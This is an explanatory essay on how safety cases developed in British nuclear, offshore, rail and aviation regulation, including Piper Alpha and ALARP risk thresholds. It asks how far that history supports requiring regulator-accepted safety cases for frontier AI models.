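# Safety cases in nuclear, offshore, rail and aviation regulation as a precedent for frontier AI

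## How safety cases entered British regulation and the AI debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The company that runs a hazardous plant or railway writes the case, and in the British regimes described here a regulator usually reads it before deciding whether the activity may go ahead. Since about 2024, several researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability) should write safety cases too, citing the older industries as precedent.

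*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope defines the conditions under which the safety case holds. The arguments distinguish a safety case from a collection of test results or a list of standards the company has met, because they explain why those results and standards add up to an acceptable risk. The reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until that explanation is convincing.

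### Two ways to write a safety rule

Safety cases are part of goal-setting regulation, which fixes the result and leaves the duty holder, the company legally responsible for showing that the activity is safe, to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive regulation instead lists the specific measures a company must take. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), by an Australian offshore safety official, gives a British example of each. The prescriptive rule, in the Power Presses Regulations 1965, barred anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had "inspected and tested every safety device" on it. The goal-setting rule, in the Factories Act 1961, was "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced". A factory inspector can check compliance with the press rule fairly mechanically. The fencing rule does not specify which parts are dangerous or what makes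 a fence secure, so someone has to decide and then justify the decision.

The prescriptive press rules were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, and Wilkinson does not treat prescription as a failure. He doubts that anyone researched the reasons for the fall, but he believes the rules would have achieved much less without active inspectors. Goal-setting has its own weakness, because a company may too easily satisfy itself that it has reached the goal. A safety case addresses this by requiring the company to write down how it intends to reach the goal and show the document to somebody competent to challenge it.

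### Nuclear sites and chemical plants

The nuclear industry came first. Under section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a nuclear site licence. Section 4 provides a power to attach to the licence any conditions that appear "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and to add to them or change them later. The licensing provisions, sections 1 to 4, do not mention safety cases.

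The duty to produce a safety case comes from those licence conditions. The *Licence condition handbook* (2017), published by the present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reprints the standard set for its inspectors. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases that justify safety from design through to decommissioning. Condition 15 adds periodic review. Condition 23, according to ONR's guidance to its assessors, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Because Parliament had banned unlicensed activity, the duty to argue for safety could be added to licences by administrative decision, without a new statute.

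Safety regulation developed differently for chemical plants. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens completed a review of workplace safety law. Its central principle was that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. This principle shaped the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the regulator it created, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Wilkinson remarks that the reform came from a planned review rather than a disaster, which is unusual in this history. On 1 June 1974, two months before the Act became law, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough after a poorly executed modification. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, and the authorities recorded another 53 casualties off-site.

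HSE appointed an expert committee, which proposed in 1976 that companies should identify their major hazards, notify the authorities and control the risks. Land-use planning and emergency plans would limit the harm if control failed. That same year an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, and the European directive that followed drew heavily on the emerging British ideas. Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, which required manufacturers to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, their installation and its management, possible major accidents, and the measures against them.

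The 1984 reports were not yet full safety cases. Barrell (1992), then head of the new offshore regulator, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that they only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements for safe operation were adequate. A manufacturer could comply with the 1984 regulations, which did not apply offshore, by describing its plant accurately.

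### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform that Occidental operated about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It began producing oil in 1976, and two years later Occidental added equipment to treat gas for export. The original design dealt with the danger of fire, but gas added a danger of explosion. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) recounts that nobody effectively revisited the design to allow for this. Occidental installed the new equipment beside the control room and underneath the accommodation.

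On 6 July 1988 the platform had two pumps for condensate, the liquid (mostly propane) that settles out of the gas. Pump A was out of service with two jobs open on it, each under its own work permit. One job, maintenance on the motor's drive coupling, had not started. For the other, fitters had removed the pump's pressure relief valve, which sat one floor above the pump and some 15 metres away from it. They had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a blank flange that nobody leak-tested.

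At about 21.45 pump B tripped and would not restart. The night-shift operators knew about the coupling job on pump A, but that work had not begun, so it was reasonable to consider restarting the pump. They apparently did not know about the valve. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and filed them by trade rather than location, so even a search might have missed the relevant one. The inquiry's best explanation is that the operators set about restarting pump A, that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate escaped through the loose flange in thirty seconds, and that it ignited. This was never proven, because most of the physical evidence had sunk and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

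Decisions made before the explosion allowed it to destroy the platform. The crew habitually kept the fire pumps on manual start so that divers would not be sucked into the intakes, and smoke and flames stopped anyone from reaching the pumps. Two neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil into a shared export line, one of them for about an hour. Some of that oil flowed back to Piper Alpha and fed a fire directly under the gas pipelines, the first of which burst at about 22.20. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but black smoke covered the helideck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived. Two crewmen of a rescue boat also died, bringing the death toll to 167.

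Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, summarised the findings for the House of Commons the same day (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control at Occidental, whose senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well. They had been warned ten months before the disaster, when a rigger died on the same platform in an accident that exposed faults in the permit system and in the handover between shifts. Those faults remained even after a court fined the company.

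Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies. Cullen complained that the old regime, which rested on prescriptive regulations, gave too little weight to auditing how Occidental managed safety. A rulebook of required equipment would not have revealed the problems with Occidental's permit system. According to Macleod and Richardson, the inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not follow it, that they lacked the training for it and that no one monitored it.

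The same evidence can also be read as a failure of enforcement. Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, told Wakeham that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations at the time of the disaster, and that Cullen had found the inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60. The two men were evidently counting different posts or using different dates. If Dobson's figure is even roughly right, it is hard to tell how far the prescriptive rules failed and how far they were not enforced, and the power presses suggest that the difference matters.

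Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that the operator of every installation should formally assess its dangers and submit the assessment to the regulator as a safety case, covering the company's management of safety, its control of major hazards, and a temporary refuge and means of escape. No new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations should mostly set goals, though some prescriptive ones should remain, and a single regulator inside HSE should oversee all offshore safety. Dobson pointed out that a committee under J. H. Burgoyne had already recommended goal-setting for the North Sea in 1980.

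Wakeham defended the approach in a later debate (Hansard, 1991). He argued that installations were too varied and complex for detailed rules to cover every situation, and that such rules would limit the flexibility needed to use new technology. By then the government had accepted all 106 recommendations. HSE's Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992. The regulations required operators to show that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk of major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable", a test known as ALARP. They came into force on 31 May 1993. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the transition that followed. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted case.

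The new division started with about 100 staff and, as Barrell reported, had 226 a year later, with a target of about 400. Its funding was to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Within a few years, Britain's offshore industry therefore got a new kind of rule and a new regulator, and funding for regulation was set to nearly triple. Any of these changes could explain any improvement in safety after 1993, so Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for written safety cases in particular than its prominence suggests.

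### The rise and end of rail safety cases

Rail came next, when privatisation divided the national railway among many companies. Regulations of 1994 required the companies that ran the track, trains and stations to have safety cases. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen chaired the inquiry into the crash as well. Revised safety case regulations followed in 2000, and in 2006 the government replaced rail safety cases with safety certificates.

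The government replaced the rail safety case after Ladbroke Grove, but its stated reason was a European directive, not that the accident had discredited the safety case. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006), Britain had to implement the 2004 directive, which gave all member states a common system of safety management and certification so that trains and operators could cross borders more easily. The memorandum cites Cullen's recommendations mainly as the source of new controls on safety-critical work, such as limits on fatigue. The accompanying impact assessment describes the old and new regimes as "broadly comparable in intention and effect".

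The two systems differed in detail. HSE had accepted a railway's safety case once, with a review after three years and no power to revoke its acceptance, and companies needed HSE's agreement before making material changes. A certificate lasts at most five years and the regulator can revoke it, but the holder only has to notify the regulator of changes. Besides harmonisation, officials wanted a system that was less bureaucratic and quicker for companies, and they wanted inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases and more time checking "on the ground" that operators were controlling their risks. After running a safety case regime for a decade, officials had decided that part of the effort that went into the documents would do more good elsewhere, though this does not amount to a judgement that safety cases had failed. The certificates have lasted, and ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, the rail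 regulator's summary of a later review, includes a proposal to merge their two parts.

### The two halves of aviation

Safety cases are well established in parts of aviation. Providers of air traffic services write them, particularly when they change their systems, and the Civil Aviation Authority publishes guidance on writing them. They also became part of British military procurement. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2003 Ministry of Defence publication that required safety cases for military aircraft.

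Before a new airliner model can carry passengers, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which it earns largely by showing compliance with a long and detailed airworthiness code. The code requires, for instance, that a full cabin can be evacuated in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Some of the code is closer to goal-setting. Manufacturers must show by analysis that catastrophic failures of onboard systems are extremely improbable, and that analysis resembles part of a safety case. But the certification decision does not depend on a single argument covering the whole aircraft.

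The phrase "as in aviation" is accurate for air traffic control and the Royal Air Force, but misleading for airliners, which most readers will picture. It also associates safety cases with air travel's safety record. The rail impact assessment put passenger deaths per billion kilometres at 0.01 by air, 0.4 by rail and 2.9 by car, but regulators certified the aircraft behind the air figure mainly under prescriptive standards.

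### The appeal to precedent in AI

Advocates of safety cases for AI usually present this history as a list of industries. Clymer and colleagues, who proposed an early framework for AI safety cases in 2024, refer to the use of safety cases in "six industries in the UK". The number matches the cross-industry review by Sujan and colleagues, which covered the automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries. If the figure comes from that review, the six are not equally strong precedents. The reviewers described car-making as an industry that had only recently begun to take an interest in safety cases. They also included railways, although the statutory safety case for mainline operators no longer existed by the time of the reviews in early 2011 (engineers still write safety cases for signalling equipment). Aviation is only a partial precedent, which leaves nuclear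 power, petrochemicals and defence as the firm ones.

Buhl and colleagues write that safety cases are common in "other safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power", and elsewhere they add autonomous vehicles. To show wider interest, they cite academics, the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute, as it is now called. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has also listed safety cases among the available practices for managing risk.

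Buhl and colleagues' main argument for using safety cases for AI is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and developers know their own systems best, so developers should choose their methods and justify them. Wakeham made a similar argument in 1991. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think safety cases give false assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

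They also propose that a developer could write safety cases for itself before any law requires them, with its own board of directors as the decision-maker. The offshore regime is no precedent for this use. Occidental's managers had been satisfied with their own safety arrangements, and Cullen's remedy was to make operators submit their reasoning to an outside body that could reject it.

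## The operator's duty to prove safety and the regulator's power to refuse

The offshore regulations of 1992 made Cullen's remedy a fixed procedure. A company had to persuade HSE that each of its installations was safe enough, rather than HSE having to prove that an installation was dangerous. After the transitional period, a company that failed to persuade HSE about an installation had to stop operating it.

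### Submission, challenge and acceptance

Wilkinson lists five features that all the UK regimes shared. The operator writes the case. The case identifies the management arrangements and equipment that are critical to safety on the installation. It sets performance standards for these, stating what a system, person or procedure must be able to do, so that someone can check later. The workforce takes part. Finally, the operator knows while writing that a competent and independent regulator will scrutinise the case and may prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings.

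Workforce involvement seems to have lagged behind the rest. In Aberdeen University's survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's 1995 evaluation, almost a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to the companies, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote them.

In HSE's Offshore Safety Division, a case manager oversaw the assessment of each safety case, and specialists in the relevant technology read it. They normally raised a concern informally first. If that did not settle the matter, they sent the company an issue note, ranked by severity. A level 1 note meant HSE could not accept the case until the company had resolved the issue, and a level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. Levels 3 and 4 covered enquiries and progress reports. The company could reply with more information, clarify its argument or change the installation.

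The division's senior managers made the final decision on the case manager's recommendation, and wrote to both the company and the workforce's representatives. They had promised to give the company a chance to resolve the issues before rejecting a case. If they still rejected it, the company could ask the members of the Executive, the statutory body above the division, to review the decision. No dispute had reached that stage by March 1995.

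Once the regulator accepted a safety case, the company was legally bound to follow the working methods it described. If the case described a permit system or a way of testing joints for leaks, running the installation differently became an offence. Inspectors therefore compared practice with the document, before accepting some cases and after accepting many others. Wilkinson reports that mismatches were not unusual, with some well-managed installations having poor cases and some poor installations having flattering ones. A regulator that only read documents would have misjudged both. Inspection is still a large part of the work. In 2021 HSE assessed 57 safety cases, carried out 114 offshore inspections and raised with operators 752 instances of non-compliance.

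The binding effect also made the documents longer. Wilkinson explains that inspectors at first pressed for great detail because it is hard to prosecute a company for departing from a vague statement. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), Thompson and Taylor, safety consultants in Aberdeen, describe the result as documents of 800 pages or more that most offshore workers never read. They complain that a case must even cover things like washbasins and rest rooms, but they want to reform the regime, not abolish it. They also point out that HSE accepts a case for the life of the installation, and can afterwards comment only on material changes and on breaches of the company's own case. Once HSE has accepted a weak argument, it is therefore hard to reopen, although HSE keeps its general enforcement powers under the 1974 Act.

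Nuclear licensing differs in that the safety case is a standing condition of the site licence.

### The first two years offshore

According to HSE's evaluation, companies submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1993. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 of them by the end of March 1995, but had finished only 92, of which it accepted 89. That left more than half of the cases for the last eight months before operating without acceptance became unlawful. A refusal late in that period would have shut down a working installation, so the deadline must have put pressure on the regulator as well as the companies.

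By the same date the assessors had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43. HSE looked more closely at the notes from a limited number of cases and found that about 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% the management of safety, a surprisingly small share given how heavily Cullen had blamed management. About 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led, in roughly equal shares, to a clearer explanation or to extra information.

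Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another undertook to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. HSE put the cost of the major changes at between about £10,000 and £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable and showed no commitment to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK. HSE got a rig that it distrusted out of British waters without formally refusing the case or having to prove that the rig was unsafe.

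Issue notes also don't record problems that companies fixed before submitting their cases. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing its case, found excessive lengths of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves on a 1970s platform and spent about £6 million on modifications. HSE argued that the prospect of scrutiny may have achieved at least as much as the scrutiny itself, but admitted that it could not easily measure this.

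The procedure worked less well for new installations, where a regulator might hope to have the most influence. HSE had received 13 design cases, some too late for its assessment to significantly affect the project. This was partly a temporary problem, because some projects were well advanced before the duty began. It was harder to fix the delay caused by the design process itself, since details emerge only as a design matures and a detailed case would therefore almost always arrive late.

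Compliance had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast. This was about half of companies' total spending on safety measures arising from Piper Alpha and the Cullen report. Managers mostly approved of the regime but complained about the paperwork, and they disagreed about how much credit it deserved. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. HSE was evaluating its own regime, although it hired the university to run the surveys of opinion and cost.

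### Does the regime work?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people were then urging American regulators to adopt safety cases. She read what she could find on the subject and argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A company that must argue that its plant is safe will collect reasons to think so. In her summary of the paper (2014), posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that reviewers have the same bias. The next day she wrote that a required process avoids the problem because the company does not choose what to show the regulator.

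She also doubts that regulators can do the job, because nobody can be an expert on every type of argument a company might make. She says a European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. The number of staff also matters. By her count, Norway had about 100 people with postgraduate-level training overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

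Peter Wilkinson had a stake in the matter, having spent ten years in HSE's offshore division and helped to develop the British regime. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, he agrees that confirmation bias is a serious problem. He says this is why Britain and Australia so strongly emphasize the regulator's challenge, which he thinks Leveson neglects. He adds that prescriptive rules have the same gap in their evidence, since they also rest on a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

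Wilkinson's reply is a good defence of a well-staffed regime. It is a weak defence of safety cases in a country that could not staff one, and Leveson's paper was about the United States. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, argue that some of the usual criticisms rest on false premises, but they consider confirmation bias a credible one.

Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim, though the series he cited began only in the late 1990s, several years into the regime. A comparison between industries is weak evidence about regulation, because drilling for oil is dangerous under any rules. Wilkinson grants that nobody has separated the effect of safety cases from the effects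 of everything else that changed. Disasters are too rare for statistical comparison, and rates of ordinary injury are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Oil and gas leaks are a better guide, since one of them began the destruction of Piper Alpha. Acheampong's regression study found a statistically significant fall in leaks across the industry between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the type and location of the installation, water depth, production and oil prices. Energy Voice, apparently reporting on the same study, put the average fall at 3.2% a year and attributed it to the safety case regime. The yearly total fell from a peak of more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011. But the study covers no years from before the regime and no installations outside it, so it can't show that the regime caused the fall.

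In 2018 the regulator warned the industry that its safety performance was stagnating, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025), and said that some oil and gas releases had come "perilously close to disaster". The next year releases rose from 101 to 125, although major releases fell from six to three, according to the BBC's *Offshore oil and gas leaks up by almost a quarter*.

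The most recent figures, in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), are unvalidated and show 92 releases in 2024 and 67 in 2025, none of them major. Most of the drop is in releases that companies had to report only under European rules, and without these the totals are 62 and 56. At least eleven of the gas and condensate releases in 2025 were larger than the 30 kilograms that probably started the Piper Alpha fire. Britain has not had another disaster on that scale in the three decades since the regulations. It had only one in the quarter-century of offshore production before them, so the record since then is encouraging but not conclusive.

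### When safety cases suit an industry better than rules

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are preferable to fixed rules under certain conditions: when experts cannot say with confidence which precise measures will make the activity safe enough, when rules are slow to change, and when companies know much more than the regulator. Safety cases are also more suitable when the activity is very risky and the rules cover only a few companies, all able to bear the cost.

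Most of this holds for frontier AI. There is no agreed list of measures that makes a frontier model safe, and developers release new models faster than legislatures amend statutes. Few companies work at the frontier, and the offshore industry's entire compliance bill would be small compared with what they spend on computing. Buhl and colleagues are less sure that the number of developers will stay small. They note that experts disagree about how large the risks are, though they find it difficult to rule out that future systems will be very dangerous.

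Companies know more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues count this in favour of safety cases, because it is efficient to have whoever knows most find good safety measures. But the same gap makes it harder for a regulator to tell a good argument from a bad one, and Wilkinson's answer to Leveson depends on the regulator being able to do so.

Offshore, the gap was manageable. The company knew its own platform best, but the assessors knew how platforms work in general and had published standards to cite. On two drilling rigs, for example, HSE objected that the equipment for separating gas from drilling mud did not meet UK standards, and the owners replaced or modified it. An assessor of AI has few such standards. Buhl and colleagues themselves describe frontier systems as "not mechanistically understood", so the developer might not be able to answer Leveson's question to the European regulator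 either.

Timing may also be a greater problem than it was offshore. A developer that submits its case shortly before release has already paid to train the model, much like an oil company that submits a design case after settling the design. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training. That would give a regulator more influence, but nobody can describe a model's capabilities in detail before training it, so the early case would contain few specifics.

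### Who can refuse a frontier model in December 2026

The main instrument so far is the company safety framework, a developer's policy for managing risk across all its frontier models. Buhl and colleagues describe the existing frameworks as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and outlining the further safeguards a model would need if it crossed one. Sixteen companies had committed to publishing one by early 2025. A safety case would have to go further and explain why a model that stays within the framework poses an acceptable risk.

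Developers do sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The outcome resembles that of the drilling rig, but the rig's owner had failed to convince an outsider, whereas OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and made the decision itself. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a company under more commercial pressure, or with lower standards, could decide to release such a model.

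European law comes closest to requiring a safety case. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. A developer that signs the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, including why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer does not need the office to accept the report before releasing the model. The Commission can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn, but it has to start that process itself, and the model may already be in use by then.

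California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

Proposals in the US Congress differ widely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and some of their precursors, so no safety case could win approval for them. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model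 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This reverses the offshore burden of proof, and under such a rule the owner of the drilling rig could have kept it working in British waters until HSE proved that a catastrophe was close.

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor any American state appears to require an accepted safety case before a developer releases a model, and the bills in Congress remain proposals. A legislature that created this requirement would need somebody to assess the cases. Wilkinson's fifth feature is a single body with competence, independence and legal power, which are currently split between different bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test frontier models, but it cannot stop a release. The European Commission has legal powers, but it did not set up the AI Office to license models one by one.

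An AI regulator would have far fewer cases to read than HSE, which was aiming for about 400 staff to oversee a little over 200 installations. Recruiting staff would be harder than handling the caseload. Leveson doubted that engineers capable of judging any safety argument would work for government wages. A regulator of frontier AI would have to hire from the same small group of researchers as the companies whose arguments it had to challenge, and those companies pay much more.

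## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it

An assessor who has the power to refuse a safety case needs some idea of how much risk is too much. The offshore regulations used ALARP, the duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. ALARP sets a limit on the risk that anyone should bear and, below that limit, compares the costs and benefits of reducing risk further.

### Three bands of risk

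HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three bands. In the unacceptable band, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. For workers, this band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who bear the risk for the wider good of society, it starts at 1 in 10,000. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. Risks between the two thresholds are tolerable, provided they are ALARP.

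HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564. Public reaction often matters more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historic risk of death was low.

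Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people an accident kills at once. HSE therefore added a criterion for major industrial sites: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. The figure reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different kinds of risk.

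### What "grossly disproportionate" costs

A company whose risks fall in the tolerable band must keep looking for ways to reduce them. Under the English court decision in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), it may reject a practicable safety measure only if the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Neither the courts nor HSE has defined "gross" precisely. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that a measure protecting workers is worth taking even if it costs up to three times the value of its benefits. For measures protecting the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. A company cannot rely on such a calculation alone or use it to avoid following established good practice.

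HSE's 1995 evaluation lists the risks that operators calculated for thirteen offshore installations, before and after planned improvements. Installation 9, a steel production platform dating from 1978, had 155 people on board, which HSE doubled to 310 to count those on leave. The operator put each person's annual risk of death at 0.0039, so the expected number of deaths was 310 × 0.0039, or 1.21 a year. The planned work would cut the individual risk to 0.00083 and the expected deaths to 0.26 a year.

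That is a saving of about 0.95 deaths a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, compared with the benchmark of about £1 million that HSE used in 2001. At today's value, the work would be worth £2.2 million a year. With a factor of three, the operator could reject it only if it cost more than about £6.5 million a year.

The operator could not have relied on the cost test for most of this work, because the platform started at almost four times the limit for workers. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for onshore chemical sites, a company above the limit must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below the limit, the company compares costs and benefits. If an engineer proposed a measure that would halve the risk remaining after the planned work, it would prevent 0.13 deaths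 a year, worth about £290,000. The operator would have to adopt it unless it cost more than roughly £870,000 a year.

Across the thirteen installations, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. These figures are operators' estimates rather than counts of actual deaths, and they partly cover work the operators had yet to do. HSE also thought it very likely that other causes had contributed, including commercial modernisation and other regulations.

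The totals may be too high. Four deaths a year among 2,254 people is about 1 in 560, some 26 times the death rate that HSE later reported for mining and quarrying. An ordinary year contains no disaster, so the recorded rate should be lower than the calculated one, and the thirteen may not have been typical. But the headcount may also be inflated. HSE defined individual risk for a person who is continuously exposed, so doubling the number on board may count the same exposure twice. If so, the totals would halve, but the 70% fall would not change. HSE similarly defended its figures by arguing that many of the errors in such calculations cancel out when one compares the same platform before and after.

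### Where the numbers come from

Engineers obtain these figures by quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often each accident will happen and how many people it will kill. Suppose a platform has one serious gas leak every ten years. If one leak in twenty ignites, and one fire in ten makes the crew's refuge uninhabitable, the platform will lose its refuge about once in 2,000 years. The analyst repeats this for every accident on the list, multiplies each frequency by the likely number of deaths, and adds up the results.

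In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992), R. P. Pape, who headed safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, explains that the best source of failure rates for quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is a company's own record of tests and breakdowns. Where that record is too thin, analysts use industry-wide averages. They then use physical models to estimate how a fire or explosion would spread. The averages already include ordinary human error, since people operated and maintained the equipment, but they may omit rare and serious violations of the rules. For example, the neglect of Piper Alpha's permit system would have been hard to detect from this kind of data.

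HSE initially set only one numerical benchmark for the new safety cases. A temporary refuge had to protect people for at least an hour, and it should fail to do so less than once in 1,000 years. Companies chose their other criteria. Pape hoped they would make pessimistic assumptions when in doubt, and stressed that the purpose was to help operators make decisions, not to hit a target.

In the 1995 survey, many managers found the method useful for ranking risks and discovering new ones, but some doubted the overall figures for expected deaths. Companies often hired contractors to do the calculations because they lacked the expertise themselves. HSE's assessors found "fundamental flaws" in the analysis for one drilling rig, and the owner had to redo much of it.

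### Why the method failed for software

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out from the records of thousands of similar valves. Software fails because of design mistakes that stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs exposes them. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how reliable anyone could show a complex program to be. Their best-known example was the requirement that an airliner system suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption they thought unreasonable. It is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

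It is hard to show that a program meets such a target. If a program fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it survives *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%. For small *p* this takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, so showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

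Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults appear early, so later testing has to find rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results may no longer apply to the repaired program.

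Nuclear regulators responded by limiting what a company may claim. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is guidance for inspectors, gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Even a claim better than about three failures in ten demands needs a robust justification. By the arithmetic above, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is laborious but possible. ONR also expects evidence of good development practice and an independent examination of the finished system. If a vital function needs more than one safety system and one of them is computer-based, at least one other should work without a computer.

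Aviation, by contrast, has largely given up on calculating a failure rate for software. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes guidelines with 71 objectives that developers of the most critical airborne software must meet. He reports that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software written under these guidelines, though some incidents had come from faulty requirements. Software can therefore be very safe without a calculated failure rate. This conclusion rests on decades of experience with similar systems, and Rushby warns that the record becomes a poorer guide as systems change.

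### A numerical limit for AI

In their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They offer this numerical limit as an illustration, and early safety cases could use a qualitative objective instead.

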